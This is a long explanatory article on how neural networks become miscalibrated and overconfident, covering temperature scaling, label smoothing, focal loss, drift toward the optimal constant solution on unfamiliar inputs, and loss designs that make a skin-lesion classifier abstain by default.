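In the lesion example with s = 10, lowering the model's confidence from 99.995% to 95% reduces the test loss from 0.50 to 0.20. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) treats calibration error as the part of a proper loss that post-processing could remove, which is 0.30 here. The remaining 0.20 reflects how poorly the model's output distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

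No real network is perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version that considers only gradual adjustments to the predictions. If the best such adjustment would lower the squared error by no more than 0.0001, then a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most 0.01.

The condition concerns the expected loss on new cases. If a classifier fits a small training set perfectly, adjusting its predicted probabilities may not reduce its training loss at all but may greatly reduce its loss on new photographs. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated.

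A model can also give wrong probabilities because it is too rigid. For example, suppose a single measurement x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. The true probability of the second class is then 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The best such curve gives about 80% on both sides of x = 1, where the true probability jumps from 50% to 100%, and more data would not help. A deep network can make the needed adjustment with a few extra layers, and with enough data, training should be able to find it.

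### Why pretrained language models come close

In pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) under log loss. Many see each piece of text only about once, so the training loss is close to a test loss, and memorising a text doesn't lower the loss later.

This explains calibration on single tokens, but a user wants to know whether an answer is right, however the model phrases it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those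 with under a billion parameters.

Their explanation extends the condition of Błasiok and colleagues. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its leading answer has a total probability of 70%. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from every phrasing of that answer, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. But to make this shift, the model must internally estimate how likely it is to end up with each answer before it produces the first token.

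Calibration should therefore fail when a model cannot estimate its final answer before it starts responding. This is usually the case when a model reasons step by step through a mathematics problem, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were poorly calibrated there. The models' most common answer was nearly always right, but they gave it much less often than that, which made them underconfident. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated.

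The theory covers models trained with log loss, on questions that resemble their pretraining data. Reinforcement learning, which uses other objectives, often breaks the calibration. Even further training with log loss may weaken it. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same in every language tested. Instruction datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, so the old overfitting problem may have returned, though neither result establishes that.

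### Temperature scaling

The simplest fix is to apply one of the adjustments just described after training. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by a single number T, the temperature, which the developer chooses to minimise log loss on held-out cases. In the lesion example with s = 10, the best T is 10/2.94, or 3.4, which lowers the confidence to 95%.

The developer fits T with a proper loss, so the optimum is still the true probability. Dividing the scores by T doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the calibration error of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters raised the error to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out set.

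A developer can train a model for accuracy and then correct its confidence with temperature scaling. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found, in a theoretical setting, that tuning for the lowest test error and then scaling gave both the best error and very good calibration. The temperature has to be fitted on spare labelled cases, and it suits only the population they came from. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling could make calibration worse on heavily corrupted images.

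### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing and focal loss act during training, and neither is a proper scoring rule. With K classes and a smoothing rate α, label smoothing mixes each training label with a uniform distribution, which lowers the correct class's target from 1 to 1 − α + α/K. If a class's true probability is p, the prediction that minimizes the expected loss is then (1 − α)p + α/K. Focal loss is −(1 − c)ᵞ ln c, where c is the probability the model gives the correct class and γ is a tunable constant. This is the log loss multiplied by a factor that shrinks as c grows.

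| Best report in a two-class problem when the true probability is | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, with or without temperature scaling | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.905 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |

At α = 0.1, a network that has fitted its training labels perfectly stops at 95% confidence, which is right for a classifier that gets 95% of new cases correct but too low for one that gets 99% correct. A hospital that accepts the network's answers only at 99% confidence or higher would have to refer every patient unless it converted the reported confidences back.

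Focal loss sets no upper limit on confidence, but it slows the rise. At 99% confidence and γ = 2, it pushes confidence up only about 0.03% as strongly as log loss does, according to a formula from Mukhoti and colleagues. They found that networks trained with focal loss were better calibrated than those trained with log loss, the Brier score or label smoothing.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, give reason to think that this success comes from two errors cancelling out. They proved that focal loss is strictly proper only at γ = 0, where it is the same as log loss. They also derived a formula that recovers the true probability from the optimal report. For γ = 2, each class's probability is proportional to

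c / [(1 − c)² − 2c(1 − c) ln c].

The formula improved calibration on a large dataset of house numbers but worsened it on CIFAR-10, where the network's overfitting had been offsetting the bias of the loss. The best γ for focal loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 0 for an 8-layer network to 2 for a 110-layer one, and to 3 with only a tenth of the data. On most of 30 further datasets, log loss did better than focal loss.

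*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) splits focal loss into a proper loss and a fixed step that raises confidence. With two classes, that step is almost the same as multiplying the log-odds by 0.95γ + 0.85. Choosing focal loss's γ is therefore much like choosing a temperature before training, without knowing how overconfident the network will be. Focal loss can also reduce accuracy. In tests on small training sets, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) found one case where focal loss gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

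### Good calibration with poor separation

After temperature scaling, the classifier in the worked example is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer with 95% confidence. A hospital can't use that confidence to decide which doubtful cases to refer, because a threshold of 0.9 would refer nobody and a threshold of 0.99 would refer everybody. To abstain usefully, a model needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

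Label smoothing can make a network's confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and varied only the smoothing rate. When they allowed an error rate of 1% among the answers given, the networks trained with smoothing could answer almost nothing. They also tested networks on a mixture of photographs and sketches, keeping only the most confident tenth of answers. Among these, a smoothing rate of α = 0.1 raised the error rate from 1.2% to 2.3% on the photographs and from 6.4% to 17.8% on the less familiar sketches.

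Label smoothing can rank answers in the wrong order because networks don't reach the optimum everywhere. At the optimum, reported confidence rises with the true probability, which keeps the order right. Compared with log loss, smoothing adds a downward push of α(P − 1/K) to the leading raw score, where α is the amount of smoothing, P is the probability that the leading answer is right, and K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the push is more than three times as strong for an answer that is certain to be right as for one with a 30% chance. Right answers therefore lose more confidence than wrong ones. Xia and colleagues largely undid the damage by dividing the leading score by the overall size of the scores and ranking answers by the result.

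Calibration methods other than label smoothing have this problem too. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that many popular ones, including temperature scaling, were useless or harmful for detecting wrong answers. Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence only when there are more than two classes. An earlier version of their work, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), explains that methods such as label smoothing and focal loss lower confidence on all answers, which leaves right answers underconfident and harder to tell from wrong ones.

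*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that suitable calibration can help detect errors in certain tasks. Zhu and colleagues agree that calibration and error detection are compatible. Their method steers training towards flat minima, weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss. It lowered confidence on wrong answers, largely preserved it on right ones, and improved calibration.

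## What networks do far from their training data

A developer can use held-out cases to correct a classifier's confidence on familiar photographs, but no such cases exist for the doctor's photograph of an unknown condition. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of classifiers becomes almost certain of some answer as nearly any input grows without limit. Kang and colleagues found instead that predictions drift towards a fixed and often unconfident output as inputs become less familiar. The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input.

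### Why a large enough input makes a classifier certain

The theorem covers networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

1. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them for good.
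2. In that last region, the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The gap between the top two scores therefore grows at a constant rate as α increases.
3. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which approaches 1 as the gap grows. The same happens with more classes.

For example, if the gap is 0.5α, confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.9999% at α = 28. The theorem does not apply to regions where two classes have identical slopes in every direction, but Hein and colleagues think this hardly ever happens in a normally trained network.

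Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the scores by 3.4 only means that the input has to be about 3.4 times larger to produce the same confidence. Letting the model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold fails too, because the confidence passes any threshold below 1 once the input is large enough.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier reported 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting images had impossible pixel values. But when the researchers clipped those values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence on each of the four datasets. Valid images can therefore produce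 the same overconfidence, although these look nothing like photographs.

Numbers in a table often have no fixed maximum. If a laboratory reports a blood measurement in the wrong units, a classifier may receive a value 1,000 times larger than any in its training data.

### The optimal constant solution

The drift is towards the optimal constant solution, which is the value of c that minimizes

(1/N) × [ ℓ(c, y₁) + … + ℓ(c, y_N) ],

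where y₁ to y_N are the training labels and ℓ is the loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so the solution depends only on the loss and the labels. The table gives it for the lesion classifier and for the earlier example in which nine patients in ten wait one day and the tenth waits 41.

| Loss | Optimal constant solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | The class frequencies | 95% benign, 5% malignant |
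| Squared error | The mean label | 5 days |
| Absolute error | The median label | 1 day |
| Log loss with a normal distribution (Gaussian likelihood) | The mean and variance of all the labels | 5 days, with a standard deviation of 12 |

The entry for log loss follows from the test for proper scoring rules, with the share of benign labels in place of p. The Brier score has the same solution for the same reason.

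Under Gaussian likelihood, the constant solution is a wide distribution because it has to cover the variation among all patients. A prediction for one patient can be much narrower if the input is informative. Drifting towards the constant would therefore widen this model's predicted distribution, which shows that it is more uncertain. The squared-error model would also drift to 5 days, but its output includes no measure of uncertainty.

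### The evidence for drift

Kang and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets, using log loss for classification and Gaussian likelihood for numerical labels. They trained a third group of models with squared error to predict the payoff of each possible answer, including abstention. They then tested the models on blurred or noisy images, sketches of objects that the models had been trained to recognize in photographs, skin-lesion images from patients in other countries, and Amazon reviews by customers who were not in the training data.

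To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate, simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the models' predictions moved closer to the constant solution, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of shift.

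Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can overstate how unfamiliar a test set is. A test set containing only one kind of training example would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the model knows that kind well. For the Amazon result, the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection may account for some of the apparent drift.

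A simpler possible explanation is that a classifier's raw scores all shrink to zero on unfamiliar inputs, which would give every class the same probability. When the classes are equally common, this is also the constant solution. The Gaussian models help separate the two explanations because their predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, which shrinking outputs would not explain. The difference matters for the lesion classifier, which would report a 50% chance that a lesion is benign if its scores shrank to zero and a 95% chance if it reached the constant solution.

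The drift can also stop far short of the constant solution, which is 10% confidence for ten equally common classes. Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 94.9% on familiar test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on noise. A drop of this size would give little protection to a hospital with an answering threshold of 0.8.

### How the signal fades

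A network layer takes the features φ from the previous layer and outputs σ(Wφ + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Only Wφ depends on the input.

The weights in a trained layer respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training examples tend to point. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so more of the signal is lost when the layer multiplies them by its weight matrix W. The next layer receives a weaker signal that is again poorly aligned with its weights. The signal keeps shrinking from layer to layer, until the network's output comes mostly from the biases.

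Suppose the lesion classifier's biases alone give "benign" log-odds of 2.94, or a probability of 95%. A familiar malignant lesion adds a signal of −6, which brings the log-odds to −3.06 and the probability of "benign" to 4.5%. If an unfamiliar malignant lesion starts with the same signal but loses half of it in each of four layers, only −0.375 remains, and the classifier reports a 93% probability of "benign".

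Kang and colleagues checked each part of this explanation on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the shift increased, Wφ became smaller in the later layers, and less of each feature vector lay in the main directions of the weights. They also calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the constant solution under both log loss and squared error. They found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches.

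Their theory explains part of this in a simplified setting. It covers two-class ReLU networks with no biases, trained in infinitely small steps on an exponential loss. As such a network becomes deeper and wider, each layer comes close to responding to only one direction in its input. If the features entering any layer have little component along that direction, the network's output is small. The experiments support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs produce such features, but the theorem does not prove it.

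A further result covers networks with one bias added at the output. Training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels, coded +1 and −1, over the examples with the smallest margin. The bias therefore matches the constant solution only if each class is as common among these hard examples as in the whole training set. If malignant lesions made up 30% of the hard cases and 5% of all cases, the bias would favor "benign" less strongly than the class frequencies do.

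Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions to the drift. In a digit classifier, adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail, produced larger features than ordinary digits in every layer and predictions further from the constant. The second exception was in a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away and raised the predicted ages. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

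### How both results can be true

The size of the signal in a layer depends on the length of the incoming feature vector and how much its direction overlaps with the learned directions. Most of the shifts that Kang and colleagues studied reduce the overlap, whereas Hein and colleagues increase the length.

| Change to the input | Length | Overlap | Typical effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
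| A sketch replaces a photograph | Similar | Lower | Moves towards the constant |
| Noise resembles a learned feature | Similar | Higher | Moves away from the constant |
| An adversary alters the image | Similar | Probably higher | Moves away from the constant |
| Every value becomes 1,000 times larger | Far greater | Similar | Approaches certainty |

The theorems are consistent with each other because the theory behind the drift assumes inputs with a length of at most 1. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 1,000 multiplies every raw score by 1,000.

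A change can miss the learned directions more easily when there are more dimensions. Suppose a layer responds to 10 directions out of 512. A random feature vector then has on average about 2% of its squared length in those directions, so the layer picks up roughly 14% of its length. If the vector is also 100 times longer than usual, the signal is still about 14 times that of a vector of usual length that lies entirely in those directions. With a single input variable, there is only one direction, so no change can miss it.

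In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. One network used GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is common in language models. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the right answer is 40,000. Both outputs are far from the mean of the training labels, which is about 3. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper limit, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

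Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results by limiting divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization. They point out that probabilities cannot diverge because they lie between 0 and 1. But the classifiers in Hein and colleagues' theorem are still overconfident, because they output probabilities that approach 1. Rocha and colleagues' warning about drift is more useful, because people are less likely to question a plausible average than a number that is obviously too large. For example, a hospital would question a predicted wait of 3,000 days but not one of 5.

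For the doctor's photograph, the prediction depends on how closely the unknown condition resembles the training images. If it has the same texture as ordinary moles, the overlap may be high and the classifier may output 99.9% benign. If it resembles nothing in the training set, the output may drift towards 95% benign, which would still send the patient home. A developer can use this drift to make the classifier abstain, but only by choosing a loss whose constant solution is to abstain.

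### Newer and larger models

Research on networks that learn new classes over time supports part of the explanation for drift. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on a sequence of tasks. The average features of classes absent from the current training data had almost no component in the directions that separated the current classes. They also proved that, when this holds, weight decay shrinks what remains of the average towards zero.

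This shrinkage can be slow. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, each training step multiplies the remaining average by 0.99999, so halving it takes about 69,000 steps. The result also applies only to averages, in which large features of individual images can cancel out, so a class with an average near zero may still contain images that the network classifies with great confidence.

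Some architectures prevent features from shrinking. As *GEODE* (2026) explains, vision transformers apply layer normalization just before the final classifier, which gives every image's features nearly the same length. The signal can then fade only through poor overlap. But Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small networks with and without normalization, so normalization does not rule out drift.

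When features do shrink, a detector can mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tests a popular detector that measures the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes. When the researchers halved the features of unfamiliar images in one large image model, the detector accepted all of them as familiar.

The training recipe matters even when the architecture and data stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 56 versions of one image classifier. Detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard recipe, and then declined slightly. Some recipes designed for higher accuracy narrowed the range of the top raw scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. The study did not measure distance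 from the constant solution, but its results give developers a reason to repeat their tests after changing the recipe.

A language model's default prediction can depend on the hard examples in its fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answers to questions the original model found hard were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, each version's predictions approached the distribution of answers to its hard training questions. Answers to the easy questions were evenly spread in both versions, so the default was the best blind guess for the hard questions rather than for the whole training set. With seven billion parameters, the model is small by current standards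 but much larger than those in the original experiments.

The evidence on tabular foundation models is mixed. These models read a whole table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove that such a model gives the same prediction for every sufficiently distant row. Their proof assumes that the model gives almost equal weight to every example in the table when predicting such a row, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They call this assumption an idealization that is defensible only for models with a single attention layer, but real models have many layers. They also do not show that the shared prediction equals the class frequencies.

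*TabularMath* (2026) provides a counterexample, in which a model continued a trend instead of falling back on a constant. The paper tested the tabular model TabPFN v2.5 on 100 families of arithmetic problems whose answers lay beyond the range of the training examples. The predictions followed the rising answers, with a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit and always predicting the mean of the test answers scores 0. But only 7.8% of the predictions were exactly right.

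### Networks that guarantee low confidence far out

Changing the loss cannot remove the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, because it only changes the network's weights, and their theorem applies to almost any weights. A guarantee requires changing the network itself. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to report low confidence on noise images, which raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

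Layer normalization is one such change, since it limits the length of the features and therefore the raw scores. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that this prevents a network's confidence from coming arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalization doesn't guarantee this, because it bounds the scores only on the training set. But the limit from layer normalization can still be far too high to be useful. With 768 features, basic layer normalization gives every feature vector a length of about 27.7. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, the gap between their scores can reach 13.9, which corresponds to 99.9999% confidence.

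Radial basis function networks have a stronger guarantee. Each class score is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γr²), where r is the distance from the input to one training example and γ is a constant. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so all the classes get nearly equal probability. If the lesion classifier were such a network, it would report about 50% benign for such an input and refer the patient. Hein and colleagues proved this guarantee and called finding a similar one for neural networks a very important open problem.

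Rashid and colleagues obtain a guarantee by adding a class that means "unfamiliar". Its score is

w₁g₁² + … + w_d g_d² + b,

where g₁ to g_d are the network's final features and all the weights w are positive. The scores of the ordinary classes are linear in the features, so the squared terms eventually overtake them. Suppose that there is one feature g, the leading ordinary class has a score of 2g, and the added class has a score of 0.01g² − 5. At g = 5 the scores are 10 and −4.75, so the ordinary class wins easily. The added class overtakes it at about g = 202. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues proved that the added class wins in almost every direction if the input is large enough.

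The table compares several methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each detector was set to accept 95% of familiar images, and the table shows how many unfamiliar inputs it then accepted by mistake. The far-away inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000, and the others came mostly from different image collections.

| Method | Far-away inputs accepted | Other unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
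| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Training for low confidence on outliers | 100% | 11.7% |
| Added class with a linear score | 20% | 5.7% |
| Added class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |
| Density model fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% |

The density model learns which combinations of features are common in the training data. It rejected every far-away input but did much worse on realistic images, so a guarantee about extremely large inputs is no evidence that a model will be cautious on realistic ones. After training on 300,000 outlier images, both versions of the added class did well on the realistic images, where squaring the features made little difference.

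The formula for the added class also has a weakness when an unfamiliar photograph produces very small features. Its squared terms are never negative, so the class's score is lowest when all the features are zero, and such a photograph gives it almost that minimum. Whether the added class still has the highest score depends on the biases, which the developer has to set through training.

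## Choosing a loss whose default output is cautious

Since outputs on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards the optimal constant solution, a designer can calculate a model's likely default before training it, and choose a loss whose default is cautious. Kang and colleagues proposed this use of their finding. In practice it takes three steps:

1. Name the action the system should take when it can tell nothing about an input.
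2. For each candidate loss, compute the optimal constant solution, then apply the rule that will turn the model's outputs into actions.
3. Keep a loss for which the result is the action from step 1, preferably by a wide margin.

Passing this check does not guarantee caution, because some inputs, such as adversarial images, push outputs away from the constant. But if a loss fails the check, the model will still answer even when its outputs have drifted all the way to the constant.

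### Naming the cautious action

The cautious action for the lesion classifier is a referral. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a system that ranks items can instead fall back on a default ranking, intervene on only some of the items, or escalate a doubtful case.

If the model predicts a quantity, the cautious output may be a wide range, which is the default under Gaussian likelihood, or a number that errs on the safe side. In the clinic example, nine patients in ten wait one day and the tenth waits 41 days. If the clinic mainly wants to avoid promising too short a wait, it can use a loss that weights each day of underestimation 19 times as heavily as each day of overestimation. Always predicting 1 day then gives an average loss of 0.1 × 40 × 19 = 76, and always predicting 41 days gives 0.9 × 40 = 36. The best constant prediction is therefore 41 days, whereas under absolute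 error it was 1 day.

Abstaining is cautious only if something safe happens next. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) mentions expert judgment and safe defaults as possible fallbacks, but some systems have neither. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway has declined to drive and put its passengers in danger. To account for this, a designer can give abstention its own payoff A instead of 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs L, answering is then the better choice when

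p > (L + A)/(1 + L).

Suppose L = 4 and the nearest dermatologist has such a long waiting list that a referral is worth A = −2. The answering threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4. At A = −4, a referral is as bad as a wrong answer, so the model should always answer. The cautious default may then be "malignant", if that leads to a prompt biopsy.

Guarantees are also harder to obtain for a system with no safe way to decline. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee that holds under any change in the inputs must either assume some structure or allow the system to decline to act on some inputs.

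### A model that predicts payoffs

Kang and colleagues worked through an example with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, using their payoffs of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their payoff-predicting network has eleven possible actions here, and the system takes the one with the highest prediction. Under squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average payoff of each action:

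naming any one class: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

abstaining: 0

With a cautious loss, the model's default output is to abstain. An ordinary ten-class classifier trained with log loss defaults to 10% for every class. If the system names the class with the highest probability, it never abstains, however low that probability is.

The payoff model can start abstaining long before its output reaches the constant. Suppose its last layer adds a signal to a bias of −3.5, and the signal for the right class is 4.5 on a familiar image, so the prediction is +1. If only a fraction f of the signal remains on an unfamiliar image, the prediction is −3.5 + 4.5f, which is negative once f falls below 78%.

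Predicting these payoffs is closely related to predicting probabilities, since a class has a positive expected payoff when its probability is above the answering threshold of 0.8. A log-loss classifier that answers only above 80% confidence would therefore also abstain by default, though perhaps only after more of the signal has faded. If it gives familiar images 99.9% confidence, the leading score is about 9.1 above the other nine. Confidence drops to 80% when that gap shrinks to 3.6, which happens when 39% of the signal is left. The comparison assumes that the signal fades equally in both networks, which an experiment would have to confirm.

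Kang and colleagues tested the payoff model on four image datasets. For one, they added noise to CIFAR-10 images. For another, they trained on product pictures of household objects and tested on photographs, clip art and other artwork. The other two datasets had the same classes in training and testing but different subclasses. The researchers compared the payoff model with an ordinary classifier without a threshold, and with an "oracle" that shows roughly how well a system could do. The oracle combined a classifier whose temperature they fitted on the unfamiliar test data with the best threshold for the payoffs.

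The payoff model, the oracle and the ordinary classifier earned similar amounts on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the payoff model and the oracle abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The payoff model's lead over the classifier grew, and was large compared with how far it trailed the oracle.

Beating the classifier is weak evidence for the method. A system that always answers earns 5a − 4 per image, where a is its accuracy, so at 60% accuracy it loses 1 point per image, while a system that always abstained would earn 0. The small gap to the oracle is better evidence, because the oracle used test data that a developer would not have. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably no better than the best existing ones for deciding when to abstain. They also say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go, and they did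 not test tasks that require a series of decisions.

### When one class dominates the training set

The same payoffs fail for the lesion classifier, because 95% of its training photographs are benign. Its constant solution is

"benign": 0.95 − 0.05L

"malignant": 0.05 − 0.95L

referral: 0

At L = 4, "benign" has a predicted payoff of 0.75 and "malignant" has −3.75. The default is to send the patient home unless L exceeds 19.

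In general, a model defaults to answering when the share of the most common class is above the answering threshold, L/(1 + L). With a threshold of 80%, a model trained on CIFAR-10 does not default to answering, because the largest share is 10%. A model trained on the 2018 ISIC training set would default to answering, because the benign share is 80.5%, just above the threshold.

A penalty just large enough to make the default output cautious is fragile. At L = 20, the default payoff for "benign" is −0.05, so even a slight remaining signal in favor of "benign" would tip the decision. Separate penalties of 99 for a wrong "benign" and 4 for a wrong "malignant" give a better margin, because the default payoffs are then −4 for "benign" and −3.75 for "malignant", both far below 0. However, the model also refers more ordinary moles.

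A developer who uses such unequal penalties should probably train the model to predict probabilities and apply the penalties afterwards. The payoffs for "benign" span 100 points and those for "malignant" span 5, so if the model were trained to predict payoffs under squared error, the same error in the probability would count 400 times as much for "benign" as for "malignant".

Rebalancing the data also changes the default. If half of the training photographs are malignant, either answer has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 at the default output, so the model refers the patient by default. But balanced training, like weighting the loss, multiplies the reported odds of malignancy for familiar lesions by 19. The model will then call a lesion benign only if the true chance that it is benign is above 98.7%, and malignant if the true chance that it is malignant is above 17.4%. Under these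 payoffs, both thresholds should be 80%. The developer can correct the reports by dividing the odds by 19, but this turns the default of 50% back into 95% benign.

Both remedies have side effects because the model also outputs the constant solution for patients with familiar conditions whose photographs are uninformative. If an ordinary patient's photograph is too blurred to use, "benign" has a 95% chance of being right, and at L = 4 it is the best answer. Any change that makes referral the default for unknown conditions will make the model refer this patient too.

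Finer classes can help if the system has to name the condition. If the most common condition makes up 40% of cases, always naming it has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 × 4 = −2, so the default is to refer. This doesn't work if any benign condition counts as a right answer, because the benign shares then add up to 95% again. Rare classes can also be hard to separate. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a network's final-layer weights for rare classes collapse together when the classes are imbalanced.

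### Losses with a built-in way to decline

Some losses give the network an extra output for declining. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, based one on betting. The network divides a stake of 1 into a bet on each of m classes and a reserve r. A bet on the right class pays o times its size, all other bets lose, and the reserve comes back unchanged. The loss is

−ln(o × b + r),

where b is the bet on the right class. Liu and colleagues proved that the problem is interesting only when o is between 1 and m. Below 1 it is best never to bet, and above m it is best never to keep a reserve.

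Suppose a model gives the same output for every input and keeps its whole stake in reserve. Moving a tiny part of the stake to a class with share q of the labels changes the expected logarithm of the return in proportion to oq − 1, which is a gain when q is above 1/o. Keeping everything in reserve is therefore the best constant output only if no class has a share above 1/o.

On CIFAR-10, any o up to 10 meets this condition. For the lesion classifier, o must be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.053. At o = 1.5, the best constant output puts 85% of the stake on "benign" and reserves only 15%. Here 1/o plays the same role as the answering threshold, with L = 1/(o − 1), so the limit of 1.053 corresponds to L = 19, and the gambler's loss has the same difficulty with imbalanced data as the payoff model.

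A cautious default can also stop a network from learning. Liu and colleagues found that when o was below 6.3 on CIFAR-10, training ended with a network that always abstained. The formula suggests that this happens because the network extracts little from its inputs early in training, so reserving everything is close to the best it can do. Once its bets are near zero, the slopes that would increase them are also near zero. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using ordinary log loss for the first 100 passes through the data.

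With o = 2.2, the network withheld answers on the 20% of CIFAR-10 test images it was least sure of and got 0.66% of the rest wrong. An ordinary classifier that withheld its least confident answers got 1.05% wrong. But the gambler's network was also more accurate when both answered everything (6.12% error against 6.79%). *Towards Better Selective Classification* argues that methods with an extra output for abstention succeed because they produce a better classifier, not because of that output, and reports better results from selecting answers by the classifier's own scores.

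*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such systems with a perfect ranking, in which every wrong answer would be withheld before any right one. The gambler's network got 6.12% of all the images wrong, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered 90% of them without a mistake. When it did answer 90%, 2.19% of its answers were wrong. Rabanser and Papernot also list distribution shift as a source of error, and recommend methods that address the shift directly.

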